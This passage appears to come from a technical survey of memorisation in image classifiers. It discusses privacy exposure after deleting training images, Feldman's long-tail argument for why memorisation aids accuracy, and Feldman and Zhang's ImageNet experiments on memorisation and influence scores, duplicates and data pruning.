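These experiments date from 2021 and 2022, and all the deletions were from sets of small images. Later studies have found the effect elsewhere. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) removed three layers of outliers from the training sets of image classifiers, and more images became exposed and accuracy fell. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) measured how important each CIFAR-10 image was for training, which correlates with exposure. When the 10,000 most important images were removed, 99.14% of the others became more important. Removing unimportant images had no such effect. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that removing some people's personal details from a language model's training text can cause the model to memorise other people's.

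The effect does not appear under every training method. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) examined it on MNIST, using differentially private training with ε = 10 and a defence that filters the training data. With the filter, even the most exposed ordinary image was much less exposed than an artificial blank image had been without it. This was a mild test, however, because handwritten digits are easy to classify and the training method already limited each image's influence.

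The likelihood-ratio attack looks less powerful than it did in 2021. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) repeated it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets, and found it much weaker against networks trained with stronger precautions against overfitting. However, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that outliers, meaning images far from the centre of their class, were particularly vulnerable even in networks that were not overfitted.

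Jebreel and colleagues also found that the set of images flagged at a very low false positive rate changed a great deal from one training run to another, while the ranking of all images by Λ was more stable. This is consistent with the near-perfect agreement in the onion experiment, where each list was based on averages over 100,000 networks, because an image's average exposure can be very stable even if its exposure in any one network depends partly on chance. But a company that deleted the images flagged in a single run would often delete the wrong ones, even without the onion effect.

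Reducing the influence of exposed images may work better than deleting them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a proposal to give the most exposed records less weight in training and add noise to every step. In a test on one benchmark, the risk fell for those records and for the rest, with no visible sign that it had shifted between the groups, though the researchers did not examine this closely. The exposed records stay in the training set and can presumably keep masking others. Limiting the influence of every image can also work. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found that clipping each image's gradient and adding very little noise reduced their attack to chance, even though the formal privacy guarantee was extremely weak. But their attack targets single images, and groups of 25 marked photographs stayed detectable on CIFAR-100 under similarly weak noise.

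## The argument that accuracy on rare cases requires memorisation

Training methods that limit the influence of single images also tend to lower accuracy. Feldman proposed that when a dataset contains many rare kinds of image, a classifier can reach the best possible accuracy only by memorising the labels of some images that have no similar images in the training set. He proved this for a simplified model of data, so its relevance to ImageNet depends on how well real photographs fit that model.

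### The premises

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A subpopulation need not match any category that a person would name, because it depends on which images the learning algorithm treats as similar.
2. The frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail. A few are common, and a great many rare ones together make up a sizeable part of the data. Feldman points to SUN, a dataset of scenes with labelled objects, where both the classes and the ways in which a bus or a person is visible follow this pattern.
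3. The training set therefore contains exactly one image from many subpopulations. Feldman calls these images singletons.
4. A classifier may be unable to label a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on an image from it, and a single image is enough to raise its accuracy there noticeably.
5. Nobody tells the learning algorithm how common each subpopulation is. In a training set of *n* images, a singleton may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/*n*, which is quite likely to turn up again among new images. It may also come from one so rare that it will practically never turn up again. One image is not enough to tell which.

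Memorising the label of a singleton from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/*n* lowers the error on new images by roughly 1/*n*. Memorising a singleton from a far rarer subpopulation gains almost nothing. Since the algorithm cannot distinguish the two kinds of singleton, it has to memorise both to get the benefit. For this, it needs to retain only the labels, not the pixels.

### The bound

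For any training algorithm A, Feldman proved that

error of A ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that A mislabels).

Both errors are the probability of mislabelling a new image, averaged over the possible datasets. The lowest possible error is what the best algorithm could achieve from the same training set, without being told the frequencies. The factor τ₁ is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

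where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E is the average over the possible values of α. A subpopulation with frequency α supplies exactly one of *n* training images with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once, or the chance that the next image comes from the same subpopulation as a given singleton. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

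This is a bound on the cost of not fitting the training labels. To get from fitting to memorisation, Feldman rearranges the definition of the memorisation score:

P(wrong | image in training) = P(wrong | image left out) − mem.

Suppose there are ten classes and the other training images give no clue to a singleton's label, so a network not trained on it is wrong 90% of the time. If the training method keeps every memorisation score below 0.5, a network trained on the singleton will still be wrong about it more than 40% of the time.

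### When the cost is large and when it vanishes

The table applies the bound to 50,000 training images and ten classes. It assumes that the algorithm guesses at random on every singleton instead of fitting it. The first row is Feldman's example, the last adapts another of his examples, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Subpopulations | Singletons, share of training set | τ₁ | Added error |
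|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, the *i*-th most common with frequency proportional to 1/*i* | 17% | 0.47/*n* | 7 points |
| 1,000, all equally common | 0% | 50/*n* | 0 |
| 500 common ones supply half the data, 1.25 billion extremely rare ones the other half | 50% | 0.00002/*n* | under 0.001 points |
| 25,000 with frequency 1/*n* supply half the data, the same 1.25 billion the other half | 68% | 0.27/*n* | 17 points |

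The first row uses Zipf's distribution, the standard example of a long tail. The training set has about 8,500 singletons, and their subpopulations together supply about 8% of new images. Guessing would label a tenth of these correctly, so the rest would add about 7 percentage points of error. Even the best algorithm has an error of about 15% here, because many new images come from subpopulations that are absent from the training set.

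The second row has a short tail. Each subpopulation supplies about 50 training images, so there are practically no singletons to memorise.

In the third row, half of the training images are singletons, yet ignoring them all barely reduces accuracy because their subpopulations are so rare. The fourth row contains the same 25,000 useless singletons plus about 9,200 useful ones. An algorithm given the frequencies could fit only the useful ones, but without them it has to fit all 34,200. The accuracy lost by not memorising therefore depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with a frequency near 1/*n*, and a large number of odd images is not enough to make memorisation worthwhile.

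Limiting memorisation usually adds less error when there is more training data. With 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's distribution, Feldman calculates that limiting every memorisation score to 0.5 adds 3.5 percentage points of error with 10,000 training images and 1.5 points with 50,000. If a dataset combines two such groups, one of each size, the same limit adds more than twice as much error for the smaller group. The same figures apply to a differentially private method that protects only the labels, with ε of about 1.8. Some of the accuracy lost in private training may therefore be impossible to recover without more data.

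### Do real photographs fit the premises?

A new photograph is almost never identical to a training photograph, so fitting a training image helps only if it also changes the predictions on similar images. Without this link the theorem would not apply, because a classifier's outputs could be reversed on only the training images without affecting its accuracy on new ones. Feldman therefore assumes that a network's prediction on a training image resembles its predictions on the rest of that image's subpopulation, and multiplies τ₁ by a number λ₁ between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the resemblance. He shows that the link is strong for nearest-neighbour classifiers when each subpopulation forms a tight cluster, and for linear classifiers in very many dimensions when the subpopulations are almost perpendicular to one another. For deep networks, he argues only that such a link is likely.

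The model also assumes that subpopulations do not overlap and that each has a single label. Small overlaps hardly change the bound, but Feldman concedes that the general case is much messier. Real photographs seem to overlap, since similar images masked one another in the experiments on the onion effect. Overlap makes memorisation less necessary, because the network can fit more of the training images using what it has learned from others. If other animal-shaped teapots let a network label the camel-shaped one correctly 70% of the time, memorising that image can improve accuracy on its subpopulation by at most 30 percentage points.

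The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later information-theoretic proof that accurate learning requires memorising singletons, but cautions that such settings may not extend to typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang accept that nobody can verify the assumed frequencies directly, so they tested the theory's predictions on ImageNet. The theory also fits a result in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), where suppressing memorisation lowered accuracy on ImageNet classes with few training images and had mixed effects on larger classes.

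One experiment seems to contradict the theory. Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that some forms of regularisation make networks worse at fitting random labels without much effect on test accuracy, and concluded that learning does not require memorisation. Feldman replies that most of these networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly but had a test accuracy of at most 78%, so they must have memorised many real labels, even if they could no longer memorise a whole dataset of random ones.

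### Telling a rare image from a wrong label

If a learning algorithm could recognise wrong labels, it could memorise the atypical images and ignore the errors. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found a way to recognise wrong labels in many cases. They trained a ResNet-9 on half of a dataset until its predictions matched every given label, then continued training on the other half only. For each image in the first half, they recorded how soon the network's prediction permanently stopped matching the given label.

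Networks forgot mislabelled images quickly and rare ones more slowly. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, ranking images by how soon the network forgot them placed a random mislabelled image ahead of a random correctly labelled one 94% of the time. Measures based on ordinary training did so 58% to 90% of the time. Removing the images the network forgot soonest could improve accuracy, while removing those it was slowest to learn reduced it.

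This does not refute Feldman's fifth premise. Maini and colleagues changed the labels of randomly chosen images, most of which probably had many relatives in the dataset. If someone labels an ordinary horse "ship", thousands of other horses contradict the label, and training on the second half soon overwrites it. Feldman agrees that memorising such an error is unnecessary and can do harm. The difficult case is a wrong label on a singleton, which no other image contradicts. In a test on CIFAR-100 with subpopulations of 32 to 500 images, forgetting time was only weakly correlated with subpopulation size. The method therefore cannot separate useful singletons from useless ones.

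Researchers looking inside networks have not separated the memorisation of atypical images from that of mislabelled ones. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the memorisation of atypical images was spread over many layers, much like that of mislabelled ones. According to *Memorization in deep learning*, removing the neurons associated with memorisation stops a network from fitting wrong labels but also lowers its accuracy on new data.

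Feldman proved that fitting a singleton's given label is still the best policy as long as that label is more likely to be correct than any other. The extra error from not fitting is then multiplied by the margin between the given label's probability of being correct and that of the next most likely label. If 10% of the labels in the Zipf example were replaced at random, the margin would be about 0.9 and the extra error would fall only from about 7 points to 6.5.

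### Useful and useless memorisation

Memorising a training image is useful if including it in training raises accuracy on some new images. Usynin and colleagues note that networks are likely to memorise all images from the tail, but that only some of these noticeably affect any test image. The memorisation score can't be used to identify them because it measures only an image's effect on its own label, so a useful image of a rare teapot and a useless outlier can both score 0.75.

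Learning artificial marks, such as a contributor's stripes, does not improve test accuracy, because no test image carries them. Feldman's theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that training and test images come from the same source. However, a network cannot learn from the training set that the stripes will be absent from test images. On ImageNet, each contributor marked 125 of 1.28 million images. If the training set were a fair sample, about one new image in 10,000 would have the same stripes, which would make them far more common than the subpopulation of a typical singleton and well worth learning. The theory can therefore help explain why networks that are good at learning rare cases also learn marks, but it does not imply that learning marks improves accuracy.

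### Combining memorised features

In Feldman's model, a memorised image helps a network classify only new images from the same subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) argues that it can also help with images from other subpopulations, because a network may combine rare features learned from different images.

The proof is for a linear model. Each example is a list of *d* features, most of which are zero, and the frequencies of the features have a long tail. The value to predict is a weighted sum of the features, possibly with random noise. There are far more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the algorithm chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

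The proof relies on most examples having at most one rare feature. The examples without rare features are numerous enough to determine the weights of the common features. Subtracting the common features' contribution from the value of an example with one rare feature then leaves the contribution of the rare one. Suppose two common features contribute 1 and 2, and the only example with rare feature *r* contains both and has the value 7. The weight of *r* must be 4. If the same subtraction on another example gives rare feature *q* a weight of 5, the model will correctly predict that *r* and *q* together contribute 9, although no training example contains both.

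Without noise, the model recovers nearly all the rare features that appear in the training set, including many that appear only once. With noise of variance σ², the error on a combination of *t* such features grows roughly in proportion to σ²*t*, and the proof works only if the frequencies fall more steeply. Memorising a singleton could improve accuracy more than its own frequency suggests, because the feature it contains may appear in many different combinations.

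Zhou and colleagues also tested the idea on small networks. Each example consisted of three handwritten digits from MNIST, stacked like the colour channels of a photograph, and the task was to predict their sum. They then added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, gave each one a value from 0 to 9, and included each in just one training example. Each test example contained two of these characters. The table gives the test loss, where lower is better. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, prevented the networks from memorising the rare characters.

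| How the network combines the three images | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a value for each and adds them | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Extracts features from each, then applies a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Extracts features from each, then applies a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three together from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The first three networks could combine what they had memorised, but the fourth could not, even though its training loss was also close to zero without weight decay. An ordinary ResNet-50 also mixes all its colour channels in the first layer. But objects in a photograph lie side by side rather than on top of one another in separate channels, so this failure may not carry over to ImageNet.

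There are two reasons to be cautious about the positive result. The test used the same drawings of the Omniglot characters as the training set, so the networks had to recall known images in new combinations, whereas an ImageNet classifier has to recognise new images of each class. Weight decay also affects everything else a network learns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memorisation. Zhou and colleagues note that memorisation can hurt when rare features are mislabelled or misleadingly correlated with other features or labels.

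### Memorising the exceptions to a shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) is about misleading correlations. Suppose a network has to distinguish cows from camels, and 90% of the training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. The background is easier to learn than the animal. A network that has learned only the background will label 90% of the training images correctly, and what happens next depends on how it handles the other 10%.

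If the network cannot memorise these exceptions, it can lower its training loss further only by learning what the animals look like. If it can memorise them, it may recognise each cow on sand by irrelevant details of that photograph. The training loss then falls to zero, and training no longer pushes the network to learn what the animals look like.

Bayat and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier whose input has three parts: a feature for the animal, a stronger feature for the background, and many random numbers specific to each image. As the training set grows, the classifier fits every training image with or without the random numbers. Without them, it relies on the animal and labels new images correctly. With enough of them, and a strong enough background feature, it labels every new image by its background. It would then be right only half the time on a test set where cows and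 camels are equally common on both backgrounds.

They also took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on other images and trained them on two real datasets. Waterbirds consists of water and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. Their method, memorisation-aware training, first trains two networks on different halves of the data and records how each one labels the half it did not train on. It then adjusts the loss of the final network so that images the first two networks mislabelled count for more and images the shortcut already gets right count for less.

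| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds | Memorisation-aware | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | Standard | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CelebA | Memorisation-aware | 92.4% | 90.5% |

On Waterbirds, standard training also produced higher estimated memorisation scores for birds on the unusual background. With the new method, the scores were lower and similar in all groups.

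It is less clear that lower memorisation caused the improvement. The method encourages the network to learn the bird instead of the background. Once it has done so, it can label a water bird on land without having trained on that photograph, so the memorisation score falls. When the researchers used known groups to choose the best network, the gain for the worst group came with a loss of 3 to 7 points in average accuracy. But when they chose without using the groups, average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.5% to 90.4%.

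Feldman's conclusion differs from that of Bayat and colleagues largely because they make different assumptions about what a network learns from an exception. In Feldman's model, fitting one image from a subpopulation improves predictions on the others. In the linear model of Bayat and colleagues, the network recognises a cow on sand by details that no other photograph shares, so λ₁ is close to zero and memorising that photograph does not help with other cows on sand. The network could also have labelled the exception correctly from a general feature, the animal itself. A singleton in Feldman's argument has to be memorised because the network has no such feature to use. Bayat and colleagues accept that memorisation can be beneficial or even essential in other cases. Their two image datasets each had two classes and one known shortcut, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes and probably many shortcuts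 of different strengths.

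## Which ImageNet photographs ResNet-50 memorises, and what they add to accuracy

Feldman's theory predicts that a network trained on long-tailed data will memorise many images, and that some of the memorised images will help it label similar new ones. Feldman and Zhang tested both predictions on ImageNet with ResNet-50. They estimated a memorisation score for every training image, measured how much accuracy fell when they removed the high-scoring images, and searched for individual training images that help the network label particular test images.

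### Estimating 1.28 million scores from 2,000 networks

The direct way to measure an image's memorisation score is to leave it out, train many networks on the rest, and count how often they label it correctly. A standard error of σ takes roughly 1/σ² networks per image, so σ = 0.05 takes 400 per image, or about 500 million for all of ImageNet. One training run took Feldman and Zhang about 50 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, so one such machine would need almost three million years to train them all.

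They made the problem manageable by leaving out many images at once:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training images and train a ResNet-50 on them.
2. Repeat this 2,000 times with a new draw each time. About 1,400 of the networks will have trained on any given image, and about 600 will not.
3. For each image, calculate

   estimated score = fraction of the 1,400 that label it correctly − fraction of the 600 that label it correctly.

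Every network contributes to the estimate for every image, so the number of training runs does not grow with the size of the dataset. The work would still take about 11 years on one eight-processor machine.

Feldman and Zhang proved a limit on the error of this procedure. With *t* networks, and with *p* as the smaller of the fraction of images kept and the fraction left out,

expected squared error ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2.

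With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 2,000, the first two terms are 0.0017 and 0.0007, and the third is negligible. The square root of their sum is 0.049, so the standard error of a score is at most about 0.05. The true error should be smaller, because the usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives at most 0.024, and much less for an image that nearly every network labels correctly.

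The limit covers only random error. The procedure also estimates a slightly different quantity from the one Feldman defines, because the networks train on 70% of the data rather than on everything except one image. In the earlier example, an odd photograph with a near-copy in the training set had a score of only 0.02. A random 70% of the data lacks the near-copy in 30% of cases, and networks that have not trained on the photograph then classify it correctly 20% of the time instead of 93%. Their average accuracy on it is therefore about 71%, which raises the estimated score to 0.24.

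The estimates therefore tend to be too high for images that closely resemble a few others. The average effect across ImageNet is modest. Training on about 70% of the images lowers test accuracy by roughly 2.5 points, which should raise the average score by about 0.025, or slightly more if a smaller training set is easier to fit.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Feldman and Zhang to check their estimates against true leave-one-out scores on a small dataset. In their published reply, they said that their estimator is formally equivalent to the naive method and differs only in obtaining all the values at once. That is correct for networks trained on 70% of the data, but it doesn't measure how far these scores are from leave-one-out scores on the full dataset. They chose 70% rather than 50% because the networks' accuracy is then closer to that of networks trained on the full dataset.

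### What the high-scoring images look like

Feldman and Zhang show photographs from the ImageNet class "bobsled" with memorisation scores near 0, 0.5 and 1. Those near 0 are typical, and those near 1 are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang judged this by eye and did not count the images of each kind. The counts matter because only the correctly labelled images can be expected to help the model classify new photographs.

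Other researchers describe similar images in more detail. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found that the easiest images in the class "black swan" were near-duplicates of each other, while the hardest were each unusual in their own way. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) used a different measure of memorisation in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*. Many of the memorised images they found have two defensible labels, such as a photograph that shows both red wine and a corkscrew, or a chair that could count as a folding chair or a rocking chair. ImageNet allows only one label per image, so a network largely has to memorise which one the dataset uses.

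Garg and colleagues' measure needs only one training run. They change an image's pixels slightly in a random direction and record how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels changes. A large change means that the loss is sharply curved around the image, which may mean that the network has fitted that image individually. On ImageNet, the curvature values had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the published memorisation scores. This figure overstates the agreement because neither list contains negative numbers, and even two unrelated lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Among the 50,000 images with the highest memorisation scores, the similarity between curvature and memorisation was 0.87, but uniformly high scores also raise the cosine.

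Curvature and memorisation scores differ most clearly on duplicates. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs that show the same picture under different labels. The memorisation scores did not rank these pairs at the top. Garg and colleagues suggest that the 2,000 networks had not trained long enough to memorise everything, and that removing 30% of the data at a time makes scores for duplicates unreliable.

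A simpler reason may also contribute. A network gives the same answer for both copies of a picture, so it cannot match two different labels. If it matches each label half the time when both copies are in training, and otherwise behaves as in the example of the odd photograph, the estimated score is about 0.6, which is high enough to count as memorised but far below the top of the ranking.

An image's memorisation score can be much lower when the training set contains another copy with the same label. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examined this problem for language models and for CIFAR-10, and reports that a record's average effect on itself was 0.495 with near-duplicates in the training set and 1.410 without. The images ranked highest by memorisation score are therefore those that are both hard to predict and without near-duplicates in the training set.

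Lukasik and colleagues report that most scores lie close to 0 or close to 1, both in their own networks and in the earlier results. The networks therefore memorise some images almost completely and others hardly at all.

### Removing the memorised images

About 32% of the training images, or some 410,000, had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Feldman and Zhang trained new networks without these images, and others without the same number of randomly chosen images. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points without the memorised images and by about 2.6 without the random ones.

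Feldman and Zhang trained only five networks for each ImageNet result, compared with 100 on CIFAR-100, but the 0.8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. He, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty* a standard deviation of about 0.2 points between training runs for Swin Transformer on ImageNet. If ResNet-50 varies about as much, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 0.13 points, about a sixth of the observed difference.

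The cause of the difference is harder to establish. The memorised set contains mislabelled photographs, and removing those should, if anything, improve accuracy. The correctly labelled atypical images therefore probably add more to accuracy than the average for the set. But high scores are more common in difficult classes, so removing images by score takes more from those classes. Sorscher and colleagues found that discarding ImageNet images by any of the scores they used made the classes more unequal in size, and that this lowered accuracy. Removing random images from the whole dataset would have kept the class sizes in proportion, so part of the 0.8 points could come from this imbalance. Removing the same number of random images from each class as were removed from the memorised set would show whether it does.

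Removing a random 32% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than the loss of memorised images alone would explain. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most of the randomly chosen images are easy and have no marginal value. But a random 32% includes only about a third of the memorised images, and removing all of those lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, so the expected drop would be about 1.1. The easy images must therefore matter as a group, even though leaving out any one of them, such as a photograph of an ordinary teapot, makes no difference while plenty of similar ones remain.

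Removing photographs from the training set also removes anything general the network could have learned from them. A photograph of a camel-shaped teapot, for example, can teach a network what spouts and handles look like. The 3.4-point loss therefore does not estimate how much accuracy a network would lose if it trained on all the images but could not memorise any.

The basic result has held up in other settings. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated the removal experiment on CIFAR-10 and three text datasets (SST-2, Yahoo! Answers and SNLI), using an estimate of the memorisation scores that takes less compute. On all four, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy clearly more than removing random ones. None of Feldman and Zhang's four reviewers disputed the removal experiment, and one called it particularly interesting. But the conference's summary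 of the reviews described the evidence for the long-tail theory as "suggestive, but not definitive".

### Training images that help with particular test images

The theory makes a more specific prediction than a drop in overall accuracy. If a training image is the only one from its subpopulation, memorising it should help with test images from that subpopulation and with few others. Feldman and Zhang looked for such cases by calculating influence, the change in accuracy on one test image that results from including one training image:

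influence = P(test image correct | training image included) − P(test image correct | training image left out).

These values come from the same 2,000 networks. The analysis includes only pairs in which both images have the same label, the training image has a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the other image is at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
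| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of all test images | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Among the tens of millions of possible pairs on ImageNet, luck alone should push hardly any past the threshold of 0.15, which is about six standard errors above zero. Chance is more likely to decide whether a pair passes when its true influence is close to 0.15. When Feldman and Zhang ran the search twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set was also in the other.

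Of the ImageNet test images in these pairs, 89% had only one strongly influential training image. This fits the theory, in which unique representatives are the images that a network can't distinguish from useless outliers. But the method is also more likely to detect such cases. Suppose two similar training photographs would each raise the accuracy on a test image from 20% to 70%, and having both is no better than having one. Leaving one out then lowers accuracy only in the 30% of networks trained without the other. Each photograph's influence is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, exactly at the threshold. With three such photographs, each would have an influence of only 0.045, so the method would detect none of them.

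The ImageNet pairs probably account for between 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points of ResNet-50's accuracy, by a rough calculation. Even if all 1,641 influences were only 0.15, they would add up to 246 correctly labelled test images, or about half a point. Feldman and Zhang report that more than 80% of the influences they found are below 0.4, which limits the total to about 1.7 points.

In a direct test on CIFAR-100, removing all the training images that appear in the pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% over 100 runs. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removed images added almost nothing to accuracy on the other test images.

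This is the most direct evidence that memorising single images can be useful. But those particular images are probably less useful than it suggests, because Feldman and Zhang used the test set to select them. On a fresh test set, some of them would have no counterpart, and other memorised images would be useful instead.

One reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper questioned its focus on single images. The reviewer argued that if removing a whole subpopulation at once lowers accuracy on it, that effect could also be called memorisation, and memorisation would then not be limited to the long tail. Feldman and Zhang replied, in their published response to NeurIPS, that learning from sets of examples is what distinguishes ordinary learning from memorisation.

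### How much of this comes from near-duplicates

The same reviewer's more serious objection was that the test set should seldom contain a match for a truly rare outlier. The pairs might exist mainly because the makers of the datasets collected several shots of one object and split them at random between training and test images. In that case, memorisation would be far less useful for photographs from a new source.

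Feldman and Zhang agree that this explains the strongest pairs. Pairs with influences above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken in one session. The photographs in weaker pairs look very similar but mostly come from different sets. In their reply, which NeurIPS published, they accept that such artefacts may make memorisation unnaturally important for CIFAR and ImageNet. They argue that it would still matter without them, because a large fraction of the pairs with influences between 0.15 and 0.3 do not look like artefacts.

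The objection has some merit for CIFAR-100. In *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019), Barz and Denzler found that 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have near-duplicates in the training set, slightly more than the 8.88% that appear in the influential pairs. For CIFAR-10, the figure was 3.3%. These percentages depend heavily on the definition of a duplicate. For *Datamodels* (2022), human annotators compared CIFAR-10 test images with the training images that most affected predictions on them, and in about 10% of cases more than half of the annotators judged that the two images came from the same scene.

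ImageNet also has duplicates, but memorising them often lowers validation accuracy. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that 797 of the 50,000 validation images (1.6%) are also in the training set, pixel for pixel, and that all of them have a different label there. The makers of ImageNet evidently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. None of these copies can be among the 1,641 pairs, which require matching labels. A network that memorises the training copy will get the validation copy wrong. When the researchers removed the copies from the training set and retrained, accuracy on the affected validation images rose.

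The same researchers also often found near-duplicates with the same label in ImageNet, such as cropped versions and shots from one session. Nobody has reported how many of the 1,641 pairs are near-duplicates of this kind. Discarding every pair with an influence above 0.4 leaves roughly 1,300, which still add at least 0.4 points of accuracy. Useful memorisation on ImageNet therefore seems real but small, unless many of the weaker pairs are also artefacts that are harder to recognise.

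### Other architectures, and retraining only the last layer

Feldman and Zhang ran two further experiments, both on CIFAR-100 only. One compared the images that different architectures memorise. They repeated the memorisation estimates with 2,000 networks each of ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet, and measured the overlap between two architectures as the number of images with estimates above a threshold for both, divided by the number above it for at least one. They used a second set of ResNet-50 networks to measure how much overlap to expect when networks differ only by chance.

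The lists were similar for all four architectures, and estimates differed more between architectures whose accuracy differed more. Architectures of similar accuracy appear to memorise largely the same images. This is plausible because, when a network fits nearly all its training images, its memorisation score for an image is close to one minus its accuracy on that image when the image is left out of training. That accuracy depends mainly on how well the rest of the dataset predicts the label. All four architectures use convolution, so the agreement may not extend to Swin Transformer.

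In the other experiment, Feldman and Zhang tried to save computing time. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and recorded its features, the numbers that enter the last layer, for every image. They then trained 4,000 new last layers, each on the features of a random 70% of the images. This was 720 times faster than training whole networks.

| | Whole network retrained | Only last layer retrained |
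|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 72.3% | 75.8% |
| Training images with a score above 0.25 | 18,099 | 38 |

Retraining only the last layer found almost no memorised images. The two methods would have found similar images if memorisation took place in that layer. The recorded features came from a network that had trained on every image, so an odd photograph of a bee already has features like those of ordinary bees when it reaches the last layer. A last layer that has never trained on the photograph therefore still labels it correctly. This explanation also fits the test accuracy, as the networks with retrained last layers matched the 75.9% of the network trained on everything, even though the retraining left out 30% of the images.

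The last layer has more than 200,000 weights, so the result is not simply due to a lack of capacity. It also means that retraining only the last layer without someone's photograph would not remove what the network had memorised about it. The method that needed less computation was also not a good substitute for finding influential pairs. It produced 457 pairs, but in most of them the two images had no visible similarity.

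### What data pruning adds

Feldman and Zhang removed the memorised images, but researchers who study data pruning usually discard the easy images and keep the hard ones, hoping to train on less data without losing accuracy. Sorscher and colleagues compared several ways of ranking ImageNet images for this purpose, including the published memorisation scores, and trained ResNet-50 networks on the images they kept.

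Training on the 80% of images with the highest scores gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them, and the memorisation score was among the best ways to rank images. The measure was top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five most likely, so small losses may have gone unnoticed. The smallest classes also had to be kept from shrinking too far. With that correction, the lowest-scoring fifth of ImageNet appears to be nearly redundant, while removing the highest-scoring third lowers accuracy by 3.4 points.

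Whether hard images are worth more than easy ones depends on the amount of training data. Sorscher and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with *N* inputs and *P* training examples, where an example is hard if it lies close to the boundary between the classes. When *P* is much larger than *N*, the easy examples already fix the boundary roughly, and hard examples locate it more precisely. When data are scarce, hard examples give too little guidance about the boundary's general direction, so keeping the easy ones works better. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same reversal.

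*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) works out which examples to keep in a similar linear problem with *N* inputs and *P* training examples. When data are abundant, labels are correct and the measure of difficulty is accurate, it is best to keep only the 2*N* hardest examples. Training on everything with a squared loss gives an error proportional to √(*N*/*P*), while training on those examples gives one proportional to *N*/*P*. With 1,000 inputs and a million examples, the selection would contain 2,000 examples, and the two expressions are 0.032 and 0.001. Part of the gain comes from correcting a weakness of the squared loss. When data are scarce and the measure of difficulty is good, it is best to keep some of the easiest examples. When the measure is poor, it is best to keep everything.

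In these models, a hard example lies near the decision boundary, among many similar examples, unlike a typical memorised photograph. A camel-shaped teapot may be far from all other teapots, and a mislabelled whippet is on the wrong side of the boundary. The theory therefore supports keeping borderline images more than keeping outliers.

Experiments with heavier pruning confirm that outliers alone are a poor training set. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of ImageNet. They ranked images by EL2N, which measures the size of the network's errors early in training. Keeping the hardest 10% gave 17.5 points less accuracy than keeping a random 10%. When they kept half the data or more, a ranking that favours hard images, based on how often the network loses a correct answer during training, often did best, but how the images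 were chosen made little difference.

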